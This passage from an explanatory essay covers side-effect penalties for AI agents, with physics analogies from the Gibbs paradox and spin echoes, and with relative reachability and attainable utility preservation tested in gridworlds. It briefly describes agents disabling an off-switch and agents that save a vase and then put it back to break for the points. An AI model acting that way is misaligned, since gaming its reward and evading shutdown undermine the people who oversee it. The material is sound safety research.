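Krakovna accepted that a penalty with weights may still use human preferences, as long as it needs less information than learning human values in general, and Armstrong fully agreed. By 2021 she thought that a useful measure probably had to include some preference information, though she was "not sure how much I like this particular example" of the bucket. She was also uncertain whether learning preferences for a side-effect penalty is any easier than learning them for everything. She thought that keeping the part about side effects separate might make a reward function easier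 for people to interpret.

### The cost of making another bucketful

Michael Cohen argued that the robot could tell most cases apart without any information about human preferences. For most utility functions, he wrote, kicking over the bucket and then mixing another with the same salts but different atoms restores about the same value as before. The loss is roughly the cost of the new bucketful, so a more expensive mixture would carry a higher penalty. A mixture with few uses would carry a lower penalty because it would affect fewer utility functions. Cohen added that all this assumes attainable utility preservation works as intuition suggests, and that he was very unsure it does.

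His reply works well for two of the three buckets. Plain water costs almost nothing to replace and the industrial water costs a good deal, so the penalties are in the right order. The idea resembles a definition from a discussion of option value outside AI research. *Hard to reverse decisions destroy option value* defines the reversibility of leaving one state for another as 1 divided by the direct cost of going back. On that definition, plain water has high reversibility, industrial water has low reversibility, and a change that nothing can undo has zero.

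But how hard it is to go back depends on what counts as going back. Replacing the husband's bath water with other water of the same composition is easy, while getting the original water back is impossible. Cohen's reply counts replacement as going back, because most utility functions don't distinguish between the original water and its replacement. The widow does distinguish between them, so the penalty is lowest for the bucket whose loss would hurt her most. The same problem arises with anything valued for its history, such as a wedding ring or a child's first drawing.

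The phrase "most utility functions" also presupposes some collection of functions. If the collection includes many that score the motion of air in a room, then a robot that walks through the room does great damage, since nobody could recreate the same currents. Armstrong used this example in his earlier post when he asked why a penalty should preserve vases and not convection currents. Cohen's estimate seems right for the kinds of goals people and companies tend to have, but choosing to sample from those kinds already uses some knowledge of human preferences.

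Cohen made a second proposal that uses such knowledge openly. A robot could look for a set of high-level features such that people's goals seem to be simple functions of those features, and then penalise irreversible changes to them. This would give the robot a state space as well as a set of weights. The proposal's success would depend on whether people's behaviour reveals the features that matter to them. For example, the robot would have some evidence that a bucket of water matters to a widow if she had kept it for years, but very little if she had filled it yesterday.

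### Describing the world by what predicts its future

Donald Hobson tried to do without preferences altogether. He proposed that the robot describe the world by the quantities that best predict what happens next. For example, knowing the average speed of the sand in a shaken box helps predict where the sand will be a moment later, but knowing only a scrambled code computed from one atom's position does not, even if the code has just as many digits.

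Hobson explained the difference geometrically. Each piece of information corresponds to a region in the space of all possible arrangements of matter. By Liouville's theorem in mechanics, the region's volume stays the same over time, but its shape can stretch and fold until it winds through the whole space. A good descriptive quantity corresponds to a region that keeps a simple shape. In a frictionless solar system, the region for total energy keeps a simple shape forever, and the region for the positions and velocities of the few heaviest bodies keeps one for a long while, but the velocities of random specks of dust soon stop being useful.

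To test an action, Hobson gives the robot an hour to carry it out and another hour to undo it. The action is reversible if some course of action in the second hour would bring all the good descriptive quantities close to the values they would have had if the robot had done nothing.

His main example is a bucket of water whose salt balance matters to a nuclear reactor. The reactor will explode if the balance is slightly off, and no human will notice that the robot tipped the bucket out and refilled it. An explosion changes the level of radiation in the atmosphere, and this level helps to predict many other things. Kicking over the bucket is therefore irreversible if the water is going to the reactor, and harmless if someone was about to throw it into the pool anyway. Hobson's method distinguishes these cases by their physical consequences, even if the water is identical, and needs no information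 about what anyone wants. It therefore directly challenges the fourth step of Armstrong's argument.

Armstrong replied in terms of macrostates, which are groups of microscopic arrangements that share the same values of a few large-scale quantities, such as temperature and volume. He accepted that reversing an action means returning to the same macrostate, but argued that people's ideas of "similar enough" do not match the physical groupings. If someone just needs a liquid of any kind, purple-tinted alcohol is a good replacement for the water, although it differs from water in almost every physical respect. With the husband's bath water, any change to the contents is irreversible, even one that leaves the physical macrostate the same.

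Hobson answered that people judge things to be more different when the difference will have important effects later. He suggested two simpler rules. Under the first, an action and its reversal together should make no difference worth tracking in the robot's world model. Under the second, they should not knowably affect large amounts of energy. By either rule, the robot may shuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, even if the order of the cards will turn out to have enormous effects, because it cannot foresee them. But it may not twitch its elbow in a way it knows will cause a hurricane.

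This answers a question that Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, later put to Krakovna. If a butterfly's wingbeat changes the weather all over the world a year later, nobody would think that side effect worth penalising, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a city surely is. Filan wondered what could distinguish the two cases except that people care about the second. Under Hobson's rules, the difference is whether the agent can predict the result.

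The rules still don't protect the bath water, though. If the robot refills the bucket and the widow never finds out, the future is almost exactly what it would have been, so the robot will conclude that it has undone the kick. By assumption, she cares about the water itself, although someone who thinks that only her distress matters could accept the robot's conclusion. The energy rule also ranks changes oddly. Warming the 50,000-litre pool by one degree takes about as much energy as an adult eats in 25 days, yet few people would mind the change.

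In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore make the idea behind Hobson's proposal more exact. An observer first chooses which variables to watch. Two histories of observations then belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might see next. For any given choice of variables, the system's dynamics alone determine a unique coarsest set of states that predicts those variables as well as possible.

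Their results support Hobson up to a point, because some coarse descriptions predict their own future better than finer ones do, regardless of who is observing. For a cubic centimetre of argon held at a fixed temperature and pressure, they calculate that a description by internal energy contains 33.3 bits of information, of which 28.9 help predict its value a millisecond later, a predictive efficiency of 0.87. A description of every molecule contains about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help predict the molecules' state even a nanosecond later.

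But the procedure begins with a choice of variables, and a different choice generally leads to different states. Shalizi and Moore conclude that "Nature has no preferred questions". An observer who wants to predict how full the bucket will be may never need to describe the salts, but one who wants to predict whether the reactor will run must include them. The splitting method for coarse models had the same dependence, since the restoration standard determined whether one locked state had to become three. A robot can use Hobson's proposal to find which further details it has to track once it knows what to predict. His example looks free of preferences because a reactor explosion affects so much that almost any starting question leads to it. The bath water, by contrast, will be included in the description only if someone asks about it.

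### How much the robot has to know

Armstrong's conclusion holds up, but it is modest. A robot needs some information about human preferences to judge what is reversible, but the argument doesn't imply that it needs all of it. Armstrong stressed this in his earlier post. People disagree enormously about morality, but much less about how a low-impact system should behave. People with very different politics and cultures could all agree that it shouldn't smash vases needlessly and needn't worry about convection currents. He concluded that defining low impact is strictly easier than specifying a complete set of human values, since one definition is compatible with many different sets of values.

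The industrial water fits this picture. Almost anyone would agree that a robot shouldn't ruin a carefully prepared mixture, and the replies by Krakovna, Cohen and Hobson each offer a way for the robot to recognise one. The bath water fits only in part. People of all views might agree that a robot shouldn't throw away a widow's keepsake, but the robot would still have to learn that this bucket is one, either from her or from something she had done, such as labelling it.

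## Two physics experiments: mixed gases and spin echoes

Whether a robot can put back a bucket of water depends partly on how someone feels about the water. Few people care which half of a box a gas molecule is in, but physicists still have to choose a standard for what counts as restoring a gas. Mixing two samples of gas can be reversible by one standard and irreversible by another. In a second experiment, with magnetic nuclei, the standard stays the same, but the coarse model omits a way to return to the earlier state.

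### Removing a partition

A partition divides a box in half. Each side holds half a mole of gas, about 3 × 10²³ molecules, at the same temperature and pressure. Someone slides the partition out, and the molecules from each side spread through the whole box.

If both halves held argon, removing the partition is easy to undo. The person slides it back in, and each half again contains half a mole of argon at the old temperature and pressure. If one half held argon and the other neon, sliding the partition back in leaves a mixture on both sides, and separating the gases takes work.

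Physicists express this difference in terms of entropy. By Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a macrostate is *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the macrostate and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. When the partition between two different gases goes, every molecule has twice as much room, so each of the *N* molecules doubles *W*. The entropy therefore rises by

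Δ*S* = *k* ln 2ᴺ = *nR* ln 2,

where *n* is the total number of moles and *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. For one mole in total, the rise is 5.76 joules per kelvin. Multiplying it by the temperature gives the least work that can separate the gases. At 300 kelvin this is about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram adult two and a half metres. These are calculated values. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) notes that it is still hard to measure directly how much entropy comes from mixing alone.

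With argon on both sides, the same count would include arrangements that differ only by a swap of identical atoms. Counting such arrangements as one makes the rise negligible.

The formula gives the same entropy increase, 5.76 joules per kelvin, for any two different gases, however similar they are. Mixing a gas with more of the same gas does not raise the entropy. Physicists call this sudden drop to zero the Gibbs paradox, after Josiah Willard Gibbs, who discussed it in the 1870s.

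Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, argued that there is no paradox, because the jump is in what people mean by "restore" and "reversible". In thermodynamics, restoring a gas means returning a few measured quantities, such as pressure, temperature and composition, to their old values. The individual molecules may be anywhere that fits those values. A chemist can restore the argon and neon by doing work, which ends up as heat outside the box. The mixing is irreversible in the sense that nobody can restore the gases without leaving some such change in the surroundings. The shopping program raised the same issue, since it could recover the user's cart but perhaps not the user's money.

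A stricter standard would require every molecule to return to the half it came from. Unmixing argon and neon would still take 1.7 kilojoules. With argon on both sides, unmixing would be impossible because, as Jaynes points out, no device could determine which half an argon atom came from unless it had tracked that atom throughout. Mixed argon and argon is therefore easier to restore than mixed argon and neon under the ordinary standard, but harder under the strict one.

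Gibbs also pointed out that the molecules might return by themselves. At any moment, the chance that all the argon and neon molecules are in their original halves is about 1 in 2ᴺ, with *N* around 6 × 10²³. Under the fairness assumption used in planning, waiting for that moment and then sliding the partition in would count as a guaranteed way to undo the mixing, though the wait would be far longer than the age of the universe.

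### Jaynes's two kinds of argon

Jaynes used a thought experiment to show that the choice of standard has physical consequences. Suppose argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, which are alike in every property anyone can measure today. Their only difference is that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, an element nobody has discovered yet, and A1 does not.

Before the discovery, a chemist who removes a partition between two samples of argon records no change in entropy, and this agrees with every available measurement. If, by rare chance, one sample were pure A1 and the other pure A2, the chemist could not tell. Sliding the partition back would restore every quantity the chemist knows how to measure, so the chemist would judge the mixing reversible.

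After the discovery, chemists can fill one half with A1 and the other with A2 on purpose. When they remove the partition, the atoms may follow the same paths as in the earlier case, but the chemists now say the entropy has risen by *nR* ln 2. By their standard, the earlier mixing was irreversible too.

The rise corresponds to the work the chemists can get from the gases. A piston made of Whifnium lets A2 through but blocks A1, so A1 pushes the piston as it expands into the whole box. If half a mole of A1 does this slowly at 300 kelvin, it delivers 864 joules. A second piston, made of another imaginary element called Whafnium, lets only A1 through, and A2 delivers a further 864 joules by pushing it the other way. The total is the same 1.7 kilojoules as before. Someone who pulls the partition out instead gets none of this work and has to supply at least as much to separate the gases again.

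Mixing the gases with the pistons is reversible, because pushing the pistons slowly back to where they started returns the work and unmixes the gases. Two routes therefore lead from the same separated gases to the same mixture, but only the route with the pistons is reversible if the surroundings must also be restored.

The discovery adds both a distinction to the chemists' state space and an action to their transition model. Before the discovery, even someone who cared which half the A1 was in could not have returned it there after the gases were mixed. Afterwards, doing so takes 1.7 kilojoules. In this story, the same discovery reveals the loss and provides the means of undoing it. Chemists might instead have found an instrument that detects A1 but cannot sort it, and then they would have learned of a loss that they still could not undo.

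### Entropy and the choice of variables

Jaynes concluded from this story that entropy is a property of the macroscopic variables that someone has chosen to observe or control. Two experimenters can correctly assign different entropies to the same arrangement of atoms because they group it with different sets of alternative arrangements. Even after the discovery of Whifnium, a chemist can keep treating argon as one gas and still correctly predict every measurement that does not involve the new elements.

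This changes how to state the second law of thermodynamics. In Jaynes's version, nobody can reliably lower the entropy by manipulating the chosen variables, whereas in the common version, entropy never decreases in an isolated system. Someone who controls a further variable can make the law appear to fail. Suppose an observer who has never heard of Whifnium watches the two pistons. The observer sees heat flow into the box from its surroundings and turn entirely into 1.7 kilojoules of work, while the argon ends up with the same temperature, pressure and energy as before. This appears to violate the second law, which forbids turning heat into work with no other change.

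Jaynes advises anyone who sees such a thing to look for a variable they have overlooked. The same advice applies to an agent with a world model. If something returns to its old state when the model contains no way back, the model is probably missing a distinction, an action or both. But finding one missing variable does not rule out others. In Jaynes's story, a third observer may know that A2 is itself a mixture of two gases, and can play the same trick on the chemist with the pistons.

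The discovery of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses, nearly made the story true. Jaynes found that it left textbooks confused about whether to count the entropy of mixing isotopes. Most substances are mixtures of isotopes, as Saunders noted in *Indistinguishability* (2013), but chemists usually treat them as uniform. This causes no practical error as long as the chemists cannot exploit the differences between isotopes.

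### Whether this makes entropy subjective

In *The Gibbs Paradox* (2018), the philosopher of physics Simon Saunders traces the idea back to the first discussions of the problem. He quotes Gibbs imagining two gases that behave identically as gases but differ in how readily they combine with some other substance. Mixing them would raise the entropy, even if every atom followed the same path as in a mixing that did not.

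James Clerk Maxwell wrote at about the same time that two gases are "the same" when no known reaction can separate them. If a later discovery made it possible to separate them, people would recognise that mixing them had wasted energy that could have done work. Maxwell concluded that the idea of wasted energy depends on our knowledge, because order and confusion exist only in relation to a mind. More than a century later, the physicist Nico van Kampen wrote that whether such mixing is reversible "depends on how discriminating the observer is", and that the entropy depends on whether the observer is "able and willing" to tell the molecules apart.

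Saunders agrees that whether mixing raises the entropy depends partly on what other processes could separate the gases, but doubts that this makes entropy subjective. Two gases count as different when their molecules differ in some property that is stable over time and affects how they move or react. Saunders calls these demarcating properties and illustrates them with coins in a box. Gentle shaking slides the coins around without turning them over, so those showing heads and those showing tails behave as two kinds. Hard shaking flips the coins constantly, so there is only one kind. The change from one kind to two is gradual and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about the coins.

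Which half of the box a molecule came from is not a property of this sort, because once the gas has settled, an argon atom from the left behaves exactly like one from the right. Saunders concludes that if particles really are identical, no better instrument will ever reveal an entropy of mixing. The ever finer distinctions in Jaynes's story therefore eventually end.

Dieks (2014) disagrees in *The Logic of Identity*. In classical physics, every atom has a path one could in principle follow. A membrane fitted with tiny computers could work out where each arriving atom had started and let through only those from one side. With such membranes, even two samples of the same gas would show an entropy of mixing. Dieks holds that the effect vanishes only because we choose to use only the usual thermodynamic quantities. Saunders replies that the computers would have to track more than 10²⁰ colliding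 particles, which he calls a supernatural power.

Saunders has the stronger argument if the question is what anyone can do. An agent can rely on a proposed way to reverse a change only if it is in the agent's transition model, and no agent has Dieks's membrane. Saunders is also right that the available actions are a matter of fact, since whether A2 passes through Whifnium does not depend on what anybody believes.

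*Work and entropy of mixing in isolated quantum systems* (Bhattacharjee, Ray and Šafránek, 2025) supports this by comparing observers whose measurements differ in how finely they can distinguish states. An observer who learns that a gas contains two kinds of particle will assign it a higher entropy, but cannot extract any more work from it if their measurements still cannot tell the two kinds apart.

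Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, compare entropy with time in special relativity. Observers moving at different speeds measure different times between the same two events, but they all agree on the time measured in any given frame of reference. Similarly, entropy may be relative to a set of available operations, while its value for any given set is a matter of fact. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, reach a similar view by a different argument. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) instead defends the older view that entropy measures our ignorance about a system, and so falls as we learn more.

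In van Kampen's phrase "able and willing", ability and willingness affect different parts of an agent's judgment of reversibility. The transition model covers what an observer is able to separate, and Saunders shows that physics settles this, so it isn't subjective. Whether the observer is willing to make the separation is part of the restoration standard, and that remains a choice, because a chemist who owns Whifnium pistons may still have no use for the difference between A1 and A2.

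An agent also can't easily tell when there are no further distinctions to find. Chemists before Whifnium would have confidently said that all argon was alike. Saunders's argument guarantees that truly identical particles will never turn out to be different, but it doesn't show that particles which seem identical today are truly identical.

An observer may also be able to tell two gases apart only some of the time. In *Thermodynamics of static*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2016) consider an observer who always recognises a molecule of one gas but recognises a molecule of the other only with probability *P*, and otherwise mistakes it for the first. For one mole of gas, half of each kind, the observer assigns the full mixing entropy of 5.76 joules per kelvin if *P* is 1 and none if *P* is 0. If *P* is one half, their formula gives about 1.8 joules per kelvin. The jump in entropy that makes the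 Gibbs paradox look strange therefore comes from assuming that an observer distinguishes the gases either perfectly or not at all.

### How scattered spins come back into step

Coarse and fine models can also disagree in the opposite direction, when a loss looks permanent in the coarse model but is reversible in the fine one. Erwin Hahn found an example by accident in 1949, while studying how atomic nuclei respond to radio pulses, and published a full account in 1950.

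The nucleus of a hydrogen atom acts like a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field it can turn about the direction of the field, like a tilted spinning top, and it turns faster where the field is stronger. Physicists call these nuclei spins. A coil around the sample picks up a signal from their total magnetisation, which is large when the spins point the same way and close to zero when they point in all directions. The experiment has five steps:

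1. A strong magnet lines up a slight majority of the spins along its field.
2. A short radio pulse tips the spins sideways. They now turn together, and the coil picks up a strong signal.
3. Because the field is slightly uneven, some spins turn faster than others. They drift out of step, their contributions cancel, and the signal fades.
4. After a time τ, a second pulse turns every spin over by half a turn about a sideways axis. A spin that was ahead of the average by some angle is now behind it by the same angle.
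5. Each spin goes on turning at its own rate, so the fast ones catch up. After a further time τ they all point the same way again, and the signal returns as an echo.

The arithmetic takes one line. Suppose a spin turns faster than the average by an amount δ. When the second pulse arrives, it is ahead by δτ, and the pulse changes this to −δτ. Over the next interval it gains δτ again, so at time 2τ its lead is

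−δτ + δτ = 0.

This holds for every value of δ, so a single pulse works for all the spins at once. Hahn's first echoes came from two quarter-turn pulses, which bring back only part of the signal. Herman Carr and Edward Purcell described the version with a half-turn pulse in 1954.

The delay between pulses is typically long enough for the signal to disappear before it returns as an echo. The University of Ottawa's NMR Facility describes a test on a dissolved silicon compound. The signal from the compound's hydrogen nuclei had a line width of 2 hertz, which corresponds to fading to 37 percent of its initial strength in about 0.16 seconds. The second pulse came one second after the first, and the echo arrived one second after that. If the fading was exponential, less than 0.2 percent of the signal was left by the time of the second pulse.

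### The part that does not come back

The second pulse cancels only those differences between spins that are the same before and after it. A spin also feels small magnetic fields from its neighbours, which fluctuate as the molecules tumble and collide. The spin's random gains and losses in the first interval do not match those in the second, so the pulse cannot cancel them. EPFL, the Swiss technical university, gives the height of the echo relative to the original signal as

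e^(−2τ/*T*₂),

where *T*₂ is a time constant that describes the loss from interactions between spins. If *T*₂ is 4 seconds and the pulse comes after 1 second, the echo reaches 61 percent of the original height. The other 39 percent is beyond the reach of the pulse.

A water molecule also drifts about 0.07 millimetres in a given direction in one second, which may take it to where the field is slightly different. A spin that was fast before the pulse may then be slower after it and fail to catch up. The resulting loss of signal is worse in a more uneven field, and the Ottawa facility warns that it can make a simple echo experiment a poor way to measure *T*₂. Carr and Purcell reduced the loss with a series of half-turn pulses, which leaves molecules less time to drift between pulses. In a field that varies steadily across the sample, fitting ten evenly spaced echoes into the same total time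 divides the exponent for this loss by 100. How much an experimenter can restore therefore depends on how soon and how often they act.

Reversibility also depends on which pulses the experimenter knows about. In 1971 Rhim, Pines and Waugh published experiments that used a different sequence of pulses to reverse the effects of magnetic interactions between neighbouring spins in solids, which Hahn's method does not reverse. This showed that part of a decay that had looked permanent was recoverable. A year later, Waugh, Rhim and Pines presented echoes as a general way of thinking about whether the motion of an isolated system can be reversed.

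### A way back that total magnetisation hides

Suppose an agent's world model contains only the sample's total magnetisation, which is zero after the signal fades. Even if the agent knows all about radio pulses, a pulse in its model rotates the total magnetisation, and rotating zero gives zero. No sequence of pulses can restore the magnetisation in this model, so the agent concludes that the loss is permanent.

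The restoration standard is the same in both models, since the experimenter wants only the total magnetisation to return. The coarse model lacks a record. *Information in statistical physics* locates the missing order in the link between each spin's direction and the strength of the field at its location. Of the four causes of disagreement between coarse and fine models, a missing record is the one that most resembles the case of the deleted file with a backup.

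The coarse state "no signal" merges samples that respond differently to the same pulse. In one sample, the spins may have drifted apart a moment ago, each at a steady rate, while in another, random disturbances may have scattered them. Both have zero magnetisation, but only the first will produce an echo. This breaks the bisimulation condition for a coarse model, because the same action leads from one coarse state to different coarse outcomes.

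The lock with three codes also broke the condition, but its owner had to know which code was set. Here the experimenter doesn't need to know the direction of any individual spin, because the same pulse works for all of them. Someone needed a finer model to discover that the pulse works, but an agent doesn't need one to use it. An agent with a coarse model could therefore recover the signal if someone added the rule that a half-turn pulse soon after the signal fades brings it back. To apply the rule, the agent would have to remember when the fading began, because it can't work that out from its current measurement of the magnetisation.

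### The dispute over coarse-grained entropy

The echo started a decades-long argument about entropy. To calculate coarse-grained entropy, physicists divide the space of possible states into cells and measure how evenly a system, or a probability distribution over its states, spreads across them, ignoring differences within each cell. Fine-grained entropy keeps all the detail, but it stays constant in an isolated system, so it cannot explain why such systems seem to run down. Coarse-grained entropy can rise, and many textbooks use it to explain irreversibility.

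An entropy defined by total magnetisation alone rises and then falls during a spin-echo experiment. *Information in statistical physics* calculates this for a sample so cold that nearly all the spins start aligned. The entropy starts at zero, climbs to its maximum as the spins fall out of step, and is back at zero by the time of the echo. For a mole of hydrogen nuclei, the maximum is *R* ln 2, the same 5.76 joules per kelvin as for the mixed gases.

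In 1959 the physicist John Blatt used the echo to argue against coarse-graining. In his view, the method rests on the claim that nobody can make fine-grained measurements in practice. Hahn's experiment showed that people can use large-scale equipment to exploit fine detail, so Blatt concluded that coarse-graining could not be the basis for fundamental arguments about irreversibility. Ridderbos and Redhead criticized coarse-graining again in 1998, arguing that the coarse-grained entropy reaches its maximum and stays there, so the echo is "completely miraculous" from a coarse-grained point of view.

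Both papers proposed that irreversibility comes from outside the system. No real sample is perfectly isolated, and small disturbances from its surroundings gradually destroy the link between each spin's direction and its local field. Philosophers call this view interventionism. Samaniego's *Causality and Intervention in the Spin-Echo Experiments* (2013) compares its classical form with a later quantum-mechanical one.

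*The Spin-Echo System Reconsidered* (Lavis, 2004) defends coarse-graining with a simulation of 500 spins that start aligned and turn at randomly chosen rates. The simulation flips the spins at time 100, and they are aligned again at time 200. Lavis divided the possible angles and rates into a 100-by-100 grid of cells and calculated the coarse-grained entropy in the standard way, following the exact motion and ignoring detail within cells only when calculating the entropy. This entropy rises until the flip and then falls back, so coarse-graining does not make the echo a miracle.

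A second way to do the calculation is to discard the detail within each cell, let the blurred distribution evolve for a while, and then discard the detail again. The entropy then never falls, and no echo appears. Lavis thinks Ridderbos and Redhead had something like this procedure in mind, and he regards it as the wrong way to apply coarse-graining.

This seems right as a point about physics. But an agent that has only a coarse world model has to use the second procedure, because it has no detailed state to follow. It predicts each coarse state from the previous one alone. Lavis shows that a coarse description can record an echo correctly when a fine calculation supplies the motion. Ridderbos and Redhead's complaint still applies to anyone who has to predict the future from the coarse description alone, as such an agent does when it asks whether it can undo an action.

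Lavis also answers Blatt. He argues that cells are needed because no collection of separate points is evenly spread at every scale. Anyone who says that a system has spread out evenly must therefore first choose a scale, however precisely they can measure the system. Lavis concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, as it is in any theory of large-scale behaviour.

The two sides also differ over whether the echo breaks the second law. Lavis counts it as a violation of the strict version of the law, on which entropy in an isolated system can never fall, but not a special one, since simulations of other simple systems also violate it. The echo is compatible with a weaker version, on which a fall is only very unlikely. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) describes a reply based on the weaker version, which treats the echo as a rare exception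 that skilful engineering makes possible. The experimenter can do this without arranging the spins one by one, because they begin in step and their own motion produces the special arrangement that the pulse then reverses. Jeener (2023), in *More on the demons of thermodynamics*, adds that Hahn's original explanation used ordinary spin physics and did not imply any violation.

The special arrangement is also fragile. When Lavis slightly altered the spins' rates at the moment of the flip, the signal did not come back. This gives the interventionists some support, since it means small disturbances can make the loss permanent. But such disturbances need not all come from outside, because the spins' effects on one another cause part of the loss in real samples.

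A different choice of state space avoids the fall in entropy altogether. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) argues that the usual entropies are a poor guide here, because they fall after the pulse and are unrelated to the part of the signal that never returns. It defines macrostates that include the molecules' positions and motion as well as their spins. The entropy then stays constant while the spins drift out of step and rises only through losses that a pulse cannot reverse. But physicists arrived at this state space sixty years after Hahn showed them what a pulse could do, and someone who had only watched the signal fade would have had little reason to choose it.

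## Game-playing agents penalised for closing off possibilities

Designers of artificial agents cannot spend decades finding the right state space for each environment, as physicists did with spin echoes. They have instead looked for a general side-effect penalty that discourages irreversible damage in any environment. They have tested several candidates in small games played by reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that try actions and learn to prefer those that bring more reward.

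### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to cross a room quickly. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the agent's reward ignores it, so the agent breaks the vase. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop a cooking robot from breaking eggs for an omelette, so the paper uses a penalty instead.

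The reachability *R*(*x*; *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is the agent's best chance of ever getting from *x* to *y*. (In a discounted version, it also falls with the number of steps the agent needs.) Suppose an action leads to state *s*, and let *b* be the baseline, the state the penalty compares it with, such as the one that doing nothing would have led to. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

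(1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *x* in the state space *S*, and |*S*| is the number of states. In a space of 100 states, an agent that could have reached all of them by doing nothing, but can reach only 60 after acting, pays a penalty of 0.4.

A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more. The paper tests both penalties in a gridworld, a game played on a small grid of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way. The quickest route is to push the box down, which jams it permanently in a corner. On a longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. It then ends up on the other side of the box, however, so it can't restore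 the exact original state. The simpler penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, and the agent jams the box. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break unless the agent takes it off, which earns 50 points. Some agents took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break, because their baseline was a world in which they had never acted and the vase had broken. The undiscounted form of relative reachability prevented this, because an agent that has saved the vase can still break it, so saving it closes off no possibilities. Comparing each action with doing nothing on that one step also prevented it, with or without discounting.

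These results depend on how heavily the penalty is weighted against the reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights in each game and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. The experiments show that a suitable weight existed, but a designer without such a score would need another way to find it.

### One vase and many specks of dust

Relative reachability is an average over states, so the penalty for breaking a vase depends on the choice of state space. Suppose a room contains one vase and *m* specks of dust. The vase is intact or broken and each speck is undisturbed or disturbed, which gives 2^(*m*+1) states, ignoring the agent's position. The agent can break the vase or disturb any speck separately by blowing on it, but it cannot reverse any of these changes. Walking across the room disturbs all the dust.

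An agent that stands still can reach every state later. With equal weights and no discounting, the penalties for crossing the room are as follows.

1. If the agent walks around the vase, it can still reach two states, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. It has lost the other 2^(*m*+1) − 2 states, so the penalty is 1 − 2^(−*m*).
2. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the state it is in. The penalty is 1 − 2^(−(*m*+1)).
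3. Breaking the vase therefore adds 2^(−(*m*+1)) to the penalty.

| Specks of dust | Penalty for walking | Penalty for walking and breaking the vase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

The vase is equally fragile in every row, but when the model includes ten specks of dust, an agent that has already decided to walk has almost no further reason to avoid the vase.

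A larger weight on the penalty would make the agent more careful with the vase, but also more reluctant to walk. Let *c* be the reward the agent loses by going around the vase, and *G* the reward for crossing the room. Some weight makes the agent cross and spare the vase only if

*G* > (2^(*m*+1) − 1) *c*.

With no dust, the task only has to be worth more than the detour, but with ten specks it has to be worth over 2,047 times as much, and with twenty, over two million times as much. If the task is worth less than that, the agent either breaks the vase or stays where it is, whatever weight the designer chooses.

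Leaving the dust out of the model, or keeping it and changing the weights on the states, brings the difference back to 0.5. For example, if the two states in which all the dust is disturbed get half the weight each and the rest get none, the penalty is 0 for walking and 0.5 for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback. But a designer who leaves the dust out, or gives most of the dust states no weight, has already decided that dust does not matter.

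The exact calculation also takes too much computation in large environments, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. The paper proposes using a set of representative states instead. A few well-chosen states could capture differences in the vase and leave out differences in the dust, but states picked at random would mostly differ in their dust.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

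Attainable utility preservation, the penalty that Turner defended in the argument about the bucket, replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent does not pursue these, but pays for changing how well it could. For each auxiliary function *i*, let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward of that kind the agent could collect from state *s* if it started with action *a*, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises its own reward minus

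λ Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

The vertical bars mean that the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects someone to switch it off could get better at almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. The drawback is that the penalty also discourages gains that could make the agent more useful.

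Turner and his co-authors tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid jamming a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet unrelated to its task. They used 30 auxiliary functions that each gave every state a random score between 0 and 1, so the functions contained no information about boxes or people. An agent that planned with a perfect model got the best outcome in all five games. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch game. As few as five random functions made the agent avoid side effects, which suggests that the ability to achieve one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to achieve others.

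Relative reachability failed two of the five games in the same experiment. Turner and colleagues attribute both failures to its baseline and to its penalising only losses, and they expect it to pass all five games with their choices for both. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer goals to states. Attainable utility preservation also becomes a form of relative reachability, under some further conditions, if its auxiliary set contains one function for each state that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. With that set, it would have the same trouble with dust.

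Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved how the new penalty relates to reversibility. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another, and back again, in at most *k* steps each way. Then no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can differ in attainable total between the two states by more than

(1 − γ^*k*) / (1 − γ),

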